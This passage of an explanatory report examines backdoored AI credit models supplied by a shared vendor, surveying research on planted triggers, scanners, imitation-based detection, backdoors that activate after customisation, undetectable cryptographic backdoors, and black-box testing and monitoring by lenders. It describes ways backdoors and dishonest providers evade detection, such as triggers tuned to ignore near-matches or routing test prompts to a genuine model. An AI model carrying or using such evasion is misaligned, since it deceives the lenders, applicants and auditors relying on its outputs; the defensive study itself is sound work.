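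*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a broader challenge, which is that two models may fail on the same question simply because it is hard. Adjusting for each question's difficulty removed most of the excess agreement between models and made some of it slightly negative. But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so if the models are all alike, a weakness they share looks like a hard question. In one test, models of the same type seemed unrelated until Jo and colleagues added different types for comparison. They could not determine whether the language models had little in common or were too similar for the method to detect what they shared.

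#### What this says about sabotage

All these studies measure accidental faults or ordinary disagreements, so a lender can't use the measured correlations to estimate how far a planted trigger would spread. A backdoor planted in one model's weights does not appear in a separately trained model, even if the two make many of the same mistakes on hard questions. Models that often disagree on ordinary applications can still share a backdoor if they were built on the same base model. To estimate the spread, the lender would need to know where the models and their training data came from.

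Natural backdoors fall somewhere in between, since the ones that Chen and colleagues found could carry over between models fine-tuned on the same data.

### Relying on a few suppliers

The Financial Stability Board's draft describes suppliers as highly concentrated at several levels, from cloud computing and hardware to base models. It warns that reliance on the same models or data could lead institutions to act alike and worsen market stress. It also notes that a supplier may change the model behind a service without giving customers enough notice. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned in a letter published on 31 August 2026 that dependence on a handful of technology providers could undermine confidence across the financial system, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

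EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes a November paper from the European Central Bank, which found that shared technology could expose institutions to common risks even when they used it for different tasks. The simplest example is an outage, which would stop a fraud filter and a credit model at the same time if they ran on the same servers.

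These warnings give good reasons to worry about concentration, but little evidence about backdoors. The June draft lists poisoning as a threat, but it describes bad data that gradually worsens a model's performance, not a hidden trigger that leaves performance almost unchanged. According to the Financial Stability Board in October 2025, limited data and a lack of transparency also made dependence on suppliers and correlations between institutions particularly hard to monitor.

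When many lenders use the same vendor, sabotage is more likely to affect many of them at once, but the average harm does not necessarily increase. Suppose every vendor has a 2% chance of being compromised each year. If 40 lenders use 40 independent vendors, an average of 0.8 lenders will be affected a year. If they all use one vendor, the average is still 0.8, but no lender is affected in 98 years out of 100, and all 40 are affected in the other two. A large vendor may be a more attractive target, which would raise the average, but it may also be able to afford better security, which would lower it. The risk of many lenders being affected at once remains in either case, and it should concern a regulator more than an individual lender.

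A shared vendor also has a better chance of discovering the fault. Suppose each tainted loan has a 1% chance of leading its lender to report a well-founded suspicion to the vendor. One lender with five such loans a month has about a 5% chance of making a report that month. Across 40 such lenders, with 200 tainted loans in total, the chance of at least one report is about 87%. The vendor could then replace the model for everyone, including the lenders that had noticed nothing. FireEye's discovery similarly helped other Orion customers.

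This advantage depends on lenders reporting their suspicions and on the vendor taking them seriously. A vendor that treats each report as an isolated scoring error may leave the backdoor in place for all 40 lenders.

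## Detection by someone who holds the weights

Suppose the vendor decides to examine the credit model in response to its lenders' reports. It holds the weights and can give an outside auditor a copy. This access helps somewhat less than it would with software, because an engineer can read a program but nobody can read a file of weights. The difference is smaller than commonly believed, though, because reading a program has never proved that it is safe.

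### Reading code

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a backdoored compiler that made a login program accept an extra password, even though the source code of both the compiler and the login program was clean.

David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes how an engineer can still catch this trick. The engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compiling is repeatable, the second result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. Model training is seldom that repeatable, so a vendor has no equally precise test.

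Sometimes a person can read all of a program's code and still not know whether it has a backdoor. Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that became part of a US government standard in 2006, relied on two published constants. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the method's output. Every step of the method was public, but no reader could tell whether anyone had that number.

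Once an investigator has the right file, a backdoor is easier to trace and remove in code than in a model. Each instruction does one definite thing, so an engineer can find the instruction that checks for the trigger, follow it to the payload and remove both. In a model, the part that responds to the trigger may not be the part that causes the payload.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, showed this with language models whose developers had planted harmless triggers. A three-word phrase made the models continue an English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal numbers as a long list of features, few of them active at once. Some features identified triggered text almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in the *residual stream*, the running total to which each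 layer adds, gave more control. In one of the best cases, switching off a group of them reduced the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points. The switch to German was easy to detect but much harder to control. The researchers also knew the triggers from the start, whereas an auditor would not.

### Searching for the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can look for unusual statistics in the weights or search for a trigger that makes the model misbehave. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded several teams to develop both approaches in a programme that began in 2020. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), weight statistics were quick to compute and worked best on small models when the auditor had other models for reference. They worked much less well on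 large models, where the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Searching for the trigger took far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

This is fairly good news for a vendor with a small credit model, because the vendor could train a set of clean reference models with little compute. The vendor would still have to adapt the method, since Reese and colleagues found that a detector built for one kind of model often failed on another. They call detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, because a trigger could be almost any text, or even an abstract idea.

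#### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft published a scanner for language models in February 2026. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the scanner needs only the model's files. It requires no training, and the auditor does not have to guess the trigger.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat training data, because language models memorise some of the text they learn from. It gives the model the marker that normally opens a user's message, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each word. The backdoored models in the tests often wrote out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger, and reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

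The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in these outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. This narrows an infeasibly large search to a list of candidate strings.

Next, it places each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and takes three measurements:

- *Attention* is the mechanism that determines how strongly each word affects the model's processing of the others. When the trigger is present, its words mostly affect one another and have little effect on the processing of the question.
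- *Entropy* measures how varied the model's next word could be. If *p* is the probability of each possible word, the entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Four equally likely words give 2 bits, while one word at 97% and three at 1% give about 0.24. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the entropy collapse in this way.
- *Divergence* measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate is in front of the question.

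The scanner combines the measurements into one score,

*L* = γ *L*(attention) + δ *L*(entropy) + ζ *L*(divergence)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings, and averages it over the questions. The lower the score, the more the candidate looks like a trigger.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it checks whether the answers to 24 different questions become alike. For a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, it checks whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubles.

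A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, so an auditor may be able to expose the backdoor with a rough guess. In the smallest model, a single fragment of a five-part trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, although other models needed more of the trigger. Li and colleagues also found that words other than the original trigger could activate the backdoors they studied. Microsoft contrasts this with software backdoors, which usually require an exact match.

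#### How well it worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored language models, with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and on 13 clean ones. It found 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a hostile sentence and five of the six trained to write insecure code, with no false alarms. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger was either not among the recurring fragments or not among the final ten.

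These results are strong, but the test was narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, many from the same few base models with different training settings, and each payload had only one trigger. A fraudster would choose a different trigger and could test it against the scanner first. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, and that they did not study triggers that vary with context. The last step also requires knowing roughly what kind of payload to look for, because it used a different measurement for each of the two payloads.

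The scanner would be difficult to use on the credit model. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, such as approval, but approval is also the model's usual answer, so the vendor would have to test each candidate trigger on applications the model normally refuses. A small model that takes in numbers and returns a score also writes no text, so it can't leak its training examples as the scanner requires. The scanner would be better suited to a language model that reads applicants' supporting letters.

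### Training a second model to imitate the first

The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested this assumption on a model they had trained to quote the villain Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. They let the model write freely 512 times, and only one sample related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and that question would not have activated the backdoor.

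This doesn't show that the full scanner would fail, because Haselhorst, Flek and Mai used one setting for choosing words instead of 510 and kept each sample short. Their trigger was also an attitude that a user could express in many ways, so there was no single phrase for the model to memorise. But an attacker could choose this kind of trigger, and we can infer little from the results on fixed phrases about how often the scanner would find it.

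Their own method looks for computation that a clean model can't imitate. The auditor needs the suspect model, another model believed to be clean, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Let *h*ₛ(*x*) be the numbers inside one layer of the suspect model when it reads prompt *x*, and *h*ᵣ(*x*) the corresponding numbers in the other model. The auditor fine-tunes the second model to make

Σ ‖*h*ᵣ(*x*) − *h*ₛ(*x*)‖²

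as small as possible, adding up over all layers and prompts. The second model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary processing. If none of the prompts activates the backdoor, it has no opportunity to learn that part. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which their internal numbers still differ.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts each, generated by a language model that had no information about the backdoors. For the Voldemort model, the difference for a group about Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above the average, even though the prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. An auditor who had never suspected a link to Harry Potter would have had a good clue. For a model that misbehaved after the word DEPLOYMENT, the highest-ranked prompts included several about being deployed.

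The method did better than chance on all eight backdoored models in the study. It gave less specific clues when the trigger was an arbitrary string, which has no related topics for an auditor to find by chance. For two models whose trigger was a meaningless suffix that unlocked harmful answers, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with crimes and weapons. This suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not reveal the suffix.

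The researchers had also added by hand a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar prompts. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights. The output is a ranking that a person has to interpret.

The method can't establish intent. It ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first for one of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Haselhorst and colleagues say this shows an effect of the model's later training but doesn't show that anyone installed it deliberately.

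They also tried to defeat their own method by training a backdoored model to stay close to the clean one internally. They conclude that the attack failed because the backdoor became unreliable, but that may be too optimistic for fraud. With one setting, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st out of 518. The backdoor also activated on 8% of inputs that should not have set it off, which might reveal it. Even so, a fraudster might accept failing on about half the applications in return for being harder to find.

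The credit vendor has an advantage over these researchers because its records contain the trigger. If it used a language model to assess applications, it could rank last month's 400,000 applications by how far the two models differed on each, and 200 of them would contain the trigger. It should not train the second model on a random sample from the same month, because a sample of 10,000 would include about five applications with the trigger, and the model might learn to imitate the backdoor. Applications from before the attack would be safer. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test this method on loan applications, so its success rate on them is unknown.

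### A backdoor that waits for customisation

A vendor that scans a base model before adapting it may miss a backdoor that works only after adaptation. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, built such backdoors into image classifiers that customers then adapted to a new task by *prompt learning*, which does not change the weights. A program learns a border of coloured pixels that makes the general model perform the new task when added to every picture. The backdoor needs both the learned border and the attacker's trigger, a small white square.

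Yang and colleagues ran six published defences on models customised, or meant to be customised, to recognise ten kinds of object. Before customisation, the trigger had no more effect on the backdoored models than on clean ones. Afterwards, it made one customised model give the attacker's answer 98.7% of the time.

| Defence | What it tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Work out a trigger for each possible answer | Rated all six backdoored models clean |
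| ABS | Find neurons with a suspiciously strong effect on the answer | Rated all six clean |
| MNTD | Recognise backdoored models after training on examples of them | Caught two of the six clearly and mostly missed the others |
| NAD | Remove the backdoor by further training | Attack success on one model went from 98.7% to 99.1% |
| CLP | Remove suspicious parts of the network | Removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
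| D-BR | Remove the backdoor by retraining | Failed, and accuracy fell from 78% to 14% |

Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on the customised models, so scanning while the backdoor was inactive can't fully explain the clean ratings, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes them to that. Scanning after customisation is necessary for a backdoor like this, but the results suggest that it isn't enough.

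Simply comparing the accuracy of the backdoored and clean models might have raised suspicion. One backdoored model scored 72% on its original task, against 76% for the clean version. After customisation, it scored 91% on the new task, against 52% for the clean version, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on similar pictures. A customer who had tried both would have noticed the difference, but might have welcomed the higher accuracy rather than suspected a backdoor.

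The attack works only if the attacker supplies the model and knows roughly what the customer will use it for, and the customer follows the supplier's instructions for matching the model's old answers to the new ones. Help Net Security reports no record of the attack in deployed systems. Yang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which is how most vendors in this comparison would adapt a model. However, the backdoor from poisoned web text that Hu and colleagues studied also became stronger after the first round of clean fine-tuning. The vendor should therefore examine the model it is about to serve, and again after each change.

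### Comparing with the original weights

Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026) describes Lazarus, a backdoor that an attacker adds to an AI agent by changing a few rarely active neurons. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the attacker needs permission to change the stored weights but does not have to retrain the model, and Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

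Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the researcher who wrote the post, says that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look for them, but that no scan can prove a model safe. He thinks reliable detection requires comparing the model with its unmodified weights, so defenders need a trustworthy copy of the original. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to make small changes throughout a model, whereas this kind of tampering makes large changes in a few places.

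Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, was less convinced about using AI agents as auditors. He points out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. An agent that finds the researchers' edits might also miss edits that an attacker designed to evade it.

A comparison with the original avoids some of this uncertainty, but how much it reveals depends on which two files the vendor compares.

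| Files | What a difference can reveal | What the comparison misses |
|---|---|---|
| The base model the vendor downloaded and the upstream developer's copy | Tampering during distribution | A backdoor from the developer's own training |
| The base model and the vendor's fine-tuned version | Large changes in a few places | A backdoor that fine-tuning has spread among many small changes |
| The fine-tuned version the vendor approved and the one on its servers | Any change to the stored weights since approval | Anything already wrong when the vendor approved it |

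The last comparison, between the approved version and the one being served, is the most conclusive because the two files should be identical. It is no harder than checking a program file, and it would expose an attack like Lazarus on the vendor's stored model even if the auditor understood none of the weights. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning requires judgement. A vendor that trained a small credit model from scratch has no base model to compare it with, but can still check that it is serving the approved version.

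### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that some backdoors would defeat any practical scanner. Their paper has separate results for an auditor who can only query the model and for one who holds the weights.

The result for queries assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. A dishonest trainer can then add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody with realistic computing power can find an input on which the clean and tampered versions differ, even if they can query both freely. The trigger contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. This result does not protect the attacker from someone who holds the weights, because the network has to contain a part that checks signatures, and an auditor might recognise it.

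The result for an auditor with the weights covers a narrower class of models. One example is a classifier built from *random Fourier features*, whose decision depends on the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Here the trainer picks the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and learns only the weights *w*ᵢ from the data. A dishonest trainer can instead pick each *g*ᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Anyone who knows the pattern can then slightly change an input to reverse the sign of nearly every cosine, which reverses the decision.

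Let *A* be any test that runs in a reasonable time, and let *n* measure the size of the secret. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even if *A* receives all the weights and the training data,

P[ *A* flags a tampered model ] − P[ *A* flags a clean model ] ≤ ν(*n*)

where ν(*n*) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. A scanner that raised false alarms on 1% of clean models would therefore catch hardly more than 1% of the tampered ones. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called *continuous learning with errors* is hard to solve. This problem is related to those behind some of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a simple neural network with one layer of random weights, based on a different hardness assumption.

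These theorems rule out a scanner that can certify every possible model from its weights alone. They do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its tests. The theorem about weights doesn't cover large language models in which training adjusts every layer, or backdoors learned from poisoned examples. It also doesn't establish how large a particular model must be before detection becomes impractical. Someone may extend it to more realistic models, but a vendor can't assume either outcome.

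The construction also depends on the trainer choosing the random numbers. If the lender or an auditor supplied them and could verify that the trainer had used them, this particular attack would fail. There is no clean original to compare the model with, because the backdoor was there from the start.

Decision trees, which sort applicants using a series of yes-or-no questions, may be easier to defend. Christiano and colleagues showed that if an attacker must make a backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, a defender can efficiently recognise that trigger when it arrives. The proof makes idealised assumptions about the inputs, but lenders use tree-based models for credit scoring.

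#### Removing what nobody can detect

A vendor may not need to find a backdoor to stop it working. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove that this is possible when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the correct credit score *f*(*x*) is a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the applicant's details. For any random set of numbers *r*,

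*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

The vendor can therefore have the model score *x* + *r* and *r*, then subtract the second score from the first, without ever giving it the application itself. If the trigger is in the last digits of the loan amount, adding *r* scrambles it. Repeating this with different random numbers and combining the results protects against the occasional wrong score. The method doesn't need the weights, and it works whether or not the model has a backdoor.

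The guarantee depends on the pattern of the correct answers, which the attacker can't change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions for answers that are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for answers that can mostly be described by a few simple waves. Loan repayment may not be that regular. If it were close to linear, a vendor with plenty of repayment records could fit its own weighted sum and would have little need for the suspect model. The result matters more as proof that a backdoor can sometimes be removed even if it can't be detected.

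### False alarms

Even a scanner that works well can produce mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Nobody knows how many models attackers have tampered with. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000, and a scanner catches 90% of those models while raising a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. It would then flag about 111 clean models for every tampered one it caught.

| Among 1,000,000 models | Tampered | Clean |
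|---|---:|---:|
| Scanner raises an alarm | 90 | 9,999 |
| Scanner raises no alarm | 10 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. An alarm still makes tampering about 89 times as likely as it was before the scan, but a company that withdrew every flagged model would be wrong more than 99 times in 100.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Microsoft's test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish such a low rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. Showing that it was below 0.009% would take more than 30,000 clean models with no false alarms.

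A second scanner could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, about 45% of the models that both flagged would be tampered with. But their mistakes may well be related, because natural backdoors could set off both scanners. Tao and colleagues found at least one natural backdoor in each of the 56 ordinary models they examined, so a scanner that searched thoroughly enough for any working trigger might flag almost every clean model.

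A scanner that returns a candidate trigger is more useful than one that returns only a score, because the vendor can test the candidate. For example, the vendor can add the string to 1,000 applications that the credit model has refused and count how many become approvals. This would quickly rule out alarms whose trigger doesn't work. If the trigger did work, the vendor would have a fault to fix, but would still need to check its training data and access logs to find out whether anyone had planted it.

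How far a scan result can be trusted also depends heavily on why the vendor ran the scan. Suppose an intruder has had access to the vendor's training machines, and investigators put the chance of tampering at 1 in 10. An alarm from the same scanner would then be right about 91% of the time. If the scanner raised no alarm, the chance of a backdoor would still be about 1.1%, and the vendor would have to decide whether that was low enough to keep serving 40 lenders.

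## What a customer can detect through a hosted interface

A lender sees only the applications it sends to the hosted credit model and the answers it gets back, which researchers call *black-box* access. It can't scan the model's weights, fingerprint the model file or read logs from the vendor's servers. It also can't postpone an update or keep an old version running.

### Indicators of compromise

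Orion's customers could inspect much more. FireEye published its detection material online, and the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security warnings, issued a short checklist. A customer could check its Orion version, look for a particular file and see who had signed it, look for a second suspicious file, and search its network records for traffic to a listed address. Federal agencies that had run an affected version also had to examine their servers' memory and storage, their networks and their cloud accounts, according to CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*.

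The tampered files were a more useful indicator than network addresses because SolarWinds had sent its customers the same few versions. SANS (2020), which trains security staff, noted that the attackers seemed to use separate infrastructure for each victim, so an address from one victim's records might never appear in another's.

If an investigator found a backdoor in the credit model and wanted to warn all 40 lenders, a fingerprint of the tampered weights would help the vendor but not the lenders. Lenders could use a version number and a range of dates to identify which decisions to review, provided the vendor reports a version with each answer. The trigger would be the most useful indicator if lenders could search for it, but publishing it would let fraudsters use it to get loans until the vendor replaced the model.

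The investigator would also need the vendor's help to get that far, whereas FireEye, as an Orion customer, could examine the copy on its own server.

### Testing

A lender can send test applications and look for odd answers. Suppose a share *p* of all possible tests contains the trigger. A random test misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

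1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each test independently has probability *p* of containing the trigger, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once, this must equal 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, the lender needs roughly 3/*p* tests. If one test in a million contains the trigger, the lender needs about 3 million tests, which is as many applications as one lender handles in 25 years. A code word of six random letters is much harder to hit, since there are about 309 million possibilities.

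However, a lender can hit the trigger without noticing, because a wrongful approval looks like any other approval. In the running example, one real application in 2,000 contains the trigger, so 6,000 applications have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Each lender sends more than that every month and still notices nothing. The lender's tests should therefore start from applications the model has already refused, as the vendor's checks on candidate triggers do.

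#### Approximate triggers

Testing is more likely to find a backdoor if the trigger doesn't have to be exact. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work on language models. If 100 variants of the one-in-a-million trigger work, the lender needs 30,000 tests instead of 3 million.

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, analyse a search for any working trigger, including ones the attacker didn't plant. If a share ρ of the candidates works, the chance that *L* random candidates all fail is (1 − ρ) to the power of *L*. The tester also has to try each candidate on several inputs to estimate its success rate. If one candidate in 10,000 works, and every candidate succeeds either at least 90% or at most 10% of the time, their formula gives about 37,000 candidates for 95% confidence. Each must be tried on 47 refused applications, for a total of 1.7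 million queries. A lender could use far fewer queries by dropping most candidates after one or two failures. But attackers can make the search harder, and Hwang and Seok cite an attack called BELT that makes triggers that closely resemble the planted one less likely to work.

The type of answer the tester sees also matters. In one artificial problem, the tester knows that the model is one of 1,536 possible backdoored models, each with a different trigger. If the tester sees which of five labels the model returns, ten well-chosen queries are enough, because each label can rule out many models at once. If the tester learns only whether the attacker's chosen label came back, it may take 1,535 queries, because each failure rules out just one model. A real lender wouldn't have a list of possible models, but it would face a similar difficulty if the vendor returned only "approve" or "refuse",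 which would give it less information than a score.

#### Targeted tests

A lender can also focus on triggers that a fraudster could plausibly use. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes DeBackdoor, a method for image models that systematically searches through likely shapes, patches and patterns. It needs only queries and a set of clean examples less than 1% the size of the training data.

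A lender testing a loan model would naturally look at the fields that applicants control. The last two digits of the loan amount have 100 possible values, so the lender can test them all by submitting 100 versions of one refused application. A trigger that combines two such fields requires 10,000 versions, and one that combines three requires a million. According to the survey, such probing may miss triggers that barely change the output. For example, a backdoor that added a few points to an applicant's score would show up only in tests on borderline applications.

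A customer can also try to disrupt the trigger by altering the input and checking whether the model's answer changes. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents a method that does this for images by reconstructing suspicious regions, without knowing what the trigger looks like. A lender could resubmit its approved applications with the loan amount rounded to the nearest $100. If the trigger was in the last digits, the model would now refuse the applications it had approved only because of the trigger. Some honest borderline cases would change too, so someone would have to review the changed decisions.

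Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a related defence that adds random noise to each input. The defence works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger that still works.

### Monitoring

*Decision drift monitoring*, which *Outsourced Intelligence* recommends, means recording what is normal for a model and investigating significant departures. The approval rate is the most obvious figure to watch. At one lender, the backdoor raises it from 87% to 87.05%, but the rate also varies by chance from month to month. If each of *n* applications has an 87% chance of approval, the standard error of the monthly rate is

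√(0.87 × 0.13 / *n*)

For 10,000 applications this is 0.34 percentage points, nearly seven times the effect of the backdoor. Suppose the lender investigates whenever the rate is so high that chance alone would produce it in only 5% of months. The backdoor would raise the share of months it investigates from 5% to about 7%.

Pooling the figures from all 40 lenders reduces the standard error to 0.053 points. The backdoor's effect is then 0.94 standard errors, and the same rule would detect it in about 24% of months. A year of pooled figures would raise the effect to 3.3 standard errors, but this would be convincing only if the normal approval rate stayed constant to within a few hundredths of a point all year, and ordinary drift can easily exceed that.

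The baseline must also be clean. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to protect the data they compare a model's results with, because poisoned reference data would make the comparison worthless. A lender that began recording its baseline after the attack would treat the five extra approvals as normal.

#### Later outcomes

Loan repayments can reveal more than approvals do, because the attacker's loans all default. The table compares the approval rate with two ways of counting defaults, assuming that 3% of ordinary loans default.

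| What to watch | Effect of the backdoor | Standard error | Effect in standard errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approval rate at one lender, one month | 0.05 points | 0.34 points | 0.15 |
| Approval rate at all 40 lenders, one month | 0.05 points | 0.053 points | 0.94 |
| Defaults among all of one lender's approvals from one month | 4.9 loans | 15.9 loans | 0.3 |
| Defaults among 150 approvals from three months, including all 15 tainted ones | 14.6 loans | 2.1 loans | 7.0 |

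Counting all of a lender's defaults does little to reveal a backdoor. The count in the last row works much better because it covers a small group, such as one loan broker's customers, in which a tenth of the loans are tainted. The lender would expect four or five defaults in that group but would see about 19. The probability of that many by chance is less than one in a million, so the group would stand out even if the lender checked several hundred others.

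An attacker could spread the applications over many brokers and employers, so the lender should also group loans by phone number, address and the bank account that received the money. Defaults take time to appear, although a borrower who never intends to repay will miss the first payment within weeks. A group with many defaults doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model, because a dishonest broker could produce the same pattern with forged payslips.

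Outcomes are even less helpful if the backdoor makes the model *refuse* good applicants, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. Appeals can reveal some wrongful refusals, but often few people appeal. *Outsourced Intelligence* mentions a case with no sign of an attacker, a 2023 class action against the US health insurer UnitedHealth alleging that an AI tool contributed to wrongful denials of care. The complaint and press reports cited a high reversal rate among appealed denials, but few patients had appealed.

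### Is it still the same model?

A lender can also test whether the vendor has changed the model. Such a test might detect an update that introduced a backdoor, even without finding the trigger. Recent research on these tests mostly concerns large language models. Their answers can vary even when the model stays the same, so the tests have to separate real changes from random variation.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and recorded these log probabilities for the first token of the reply. Their test measures the difference between the averages from two periods, then shuffles the samples between the periods many times. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large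 as the real one, the model has probably changed. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only the text of the reply. The researchers look for prompts that make the model almost equally likely to begin with either of two tokens. A tiny change in the weights can make it begin with the same one every time. If an unchanged model picks each token half the time, the chance of a false alarm, in which all *n* replies begin the same way, is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 25% with three replies and 0.2% with ten. The researchers combined the results from five prompts, with three replies to each.

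| Test | What the service must return | Accuracy score | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Log probabilities | Probabilities for the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied prompts | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer replies | Text | 0.670 | $146 |

The accuracy score is the probability that the test gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result for tied prompts comes from a different set of models, so small differences in the table are unreliable. Frequent testing also produces many false alarms, about 88 a year for an hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate.

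Real services change often. The log-probability test found 37 suspected changes in 189 services over more than four months. When the researchers asked four providers about some of them, two did not reply and two would not give details. The test with tied prompts found eight lasting changes in 53 services over 23 days. A provider's public change log confirmed that one of these happened because the provider had redirected requests to a different model. An alarm therefore gives the customer a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't reveal what changed or why. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider may change a model's configuration but still consider it the same model and keep the same version name.

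#### Partial substitution

A provider might send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this with a local copy of the model that the provider claims to serve. It calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it, adjusts for the provider's ordinary settings, and counts the replies that remain extremely surprising. On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, and the test never detected it, even with 400 requests.

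A credit vendor's own model is rarely public, so a lender usually couldn't run this test. The test is also designed to detect substitution on a far larger scale than the backdoor in the running example, which changes 0.05% of decisions. A random sample of 200 applications would have only about a 10% chance of including any with the trigger.

Dishonest providers can also evade tests by recognising the test questions and sending them to the genuine model, a possibility considered in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Its test allows for partial substitution, in which the provider uses a different model for only some requests. However, *API-TAIL* found that an adapted version of the test never detected 10% substitution once it had to tolerate legitimate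 differences in settings. *API-TAIL* was comparing the test with its own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

A small credit model is easier to check. If it always gives the same score to the same application, the lender can resend 200 old applications every night and check that the scores match the earlier ones to the last decimal place. If the vendor returns only decisions, the lender should choose applications close to the cut-off, where a small change in the model can change the decision. These checks would reveal most retraining, including retraining that planted a backdoor. They would not reveal a backdoor that was there from the start, or a routing rule that affected only applications with the trigger. They would also miss the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed to be undetectable through queries.

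### Six weeks to explain an accident

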